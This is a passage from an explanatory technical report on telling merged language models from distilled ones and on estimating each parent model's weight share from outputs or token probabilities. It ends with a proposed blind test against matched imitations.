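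Real distillation is less exact, so a test may be able to find differences. It can also leave little resemblance to the teacher. In seven cases that Ritch examined, the median output distance was 0.987 between the distilled model and its teacher, and 0.796 between the developers' starting model and the teacher. The medians therefore provide no evidence that distillation brought the outputs closer. An output distance of about 1 can't rule out distillation, although there are too few cases, with very wide uncertainty, to show that distillation pushes models apart.

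Confusing distillation with reuse of the weights matters most to someone who has to prove that a company obtained leaked weights. An owner whose terms forbid training on a model's answers may object to distillation as well.

### Why behaviour does not give the shares

Reading a share from outputs requires a rule for how behaviour changes as weights mix. Suppose parent A gives a certain word a probability of 99%, parent B gives it 10%, and the merge gives it 80%. If probabilities mixed in proportion to the shares, A's share $\alpha$ would satisfy

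$$0.10 + 0.89\,\alpha = 0.80$$

which gives 79%. If the logarithms of the odds mixed in proportion instead, the share would be 53%. A real network need not follow either rule, and the Laya experiments described earlier show how far off a simple reading can be, since a 10% share there kept 31% of the fine-tune's gain in accuracy.

None of the studies described in this section estimates shares from outputs alone. An inspector who has the candidates' weights could try to work out the missing rule by experiment, using several methods to make merges with known shares and finding which merges' outputs are most similar to the suspect's. Trying nine shares with each of six methods would take 54 merges, or about $8 in computing at the earlier price for 7B models, not counting the cost of testing them. However, several recipes might match equally well, and so might a distilled model.

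Complete token probabilities may be more useful, because they reveal part of the weights. A model calculates its score for every word by multiplying its last internal values by an output matrix. With 4,096 internal values and a vocabulary of 32,000 words, the lists of scores can vary in only 4,096 independent directions, which the output matrix determines. The token-probability test in the first table compares these directions, which is how it could score FuseLLM at 0.9999 with Llama 2 7B and almost zero with the two models that supplied only behaviour.

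The same fact could in principle reveal shares. Suppose the three weights in the toy family are output weights for three words, and the model has one internal value, $h$, that changes with the prompt. The 60/40 merge gives the words scores of $1.06h$, $-0.50h$ and $0.28h$. Probabilities reveal only the differences between scores, which are $1.56h$ between the first and second words and $0.78h$ between the third and second. The ratio is 2 for every prompt. If A's share is $\alpha$, then

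$$\frac{1.5 + 0.1\,\alpha}{0.9 - 0.2\,\alpha} = 2$$

and $\alpha$ is 0.6. No assumption about behaviour is necessary, because $h$ cancels out.

For a real model, the inspector would again use least squares to find the shares at which the parents' mixed output matrix best fits the observed directions. This would require thousands of complete probability lists, but many services return only the few most likely words. The result would also describe only the output matrix, which the builder may have merged in different proportions from the rest of the model, or which fine-tuning may have barely changed.

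### A blind test against matched imitations

To find out whether these methods detect copied weights or only similar behaviour, researchers would need merges and distilled models that behave alike. They could merge two fine-tunes, A and B, then train other models on the merge's answers. Some of these distilled models should start from the same base model as A and B, and others from an unrelated one. Researchers should also train a separate group of models directly on A's and B's training data.

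The researchers would train each imitation until it agreed with A and with B about as often as the merge did, checking on prompts they had not used in training. Suppose that on 10% of prompts exactly one of the two models, the merge or its imitation, agrees with A. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference in their agreement rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.3\%$$

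so matching them to within one percentage point is practical. The test set should include several merging methods and shares, and siblings of A and B that contributed nothing.

An independent group would hide the models' names and give each testing team either text alone, token probabilities or activations. The teams would name each model's family and any parents they could identify, say whether it contains the parents' weights or only imitates them, and estimate each parent's share where they could. Imitations built on the same base model would be the hardest case, because they inherit the base model's weights but not those of A or B. If teams with only text label those imitations as merges as often as they label the real merges, text alone can't support an accusation of copying. If teams with activations or complete probabilities do better, an owner or regulator would know which access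 to demand from a developer who won't release the weights.
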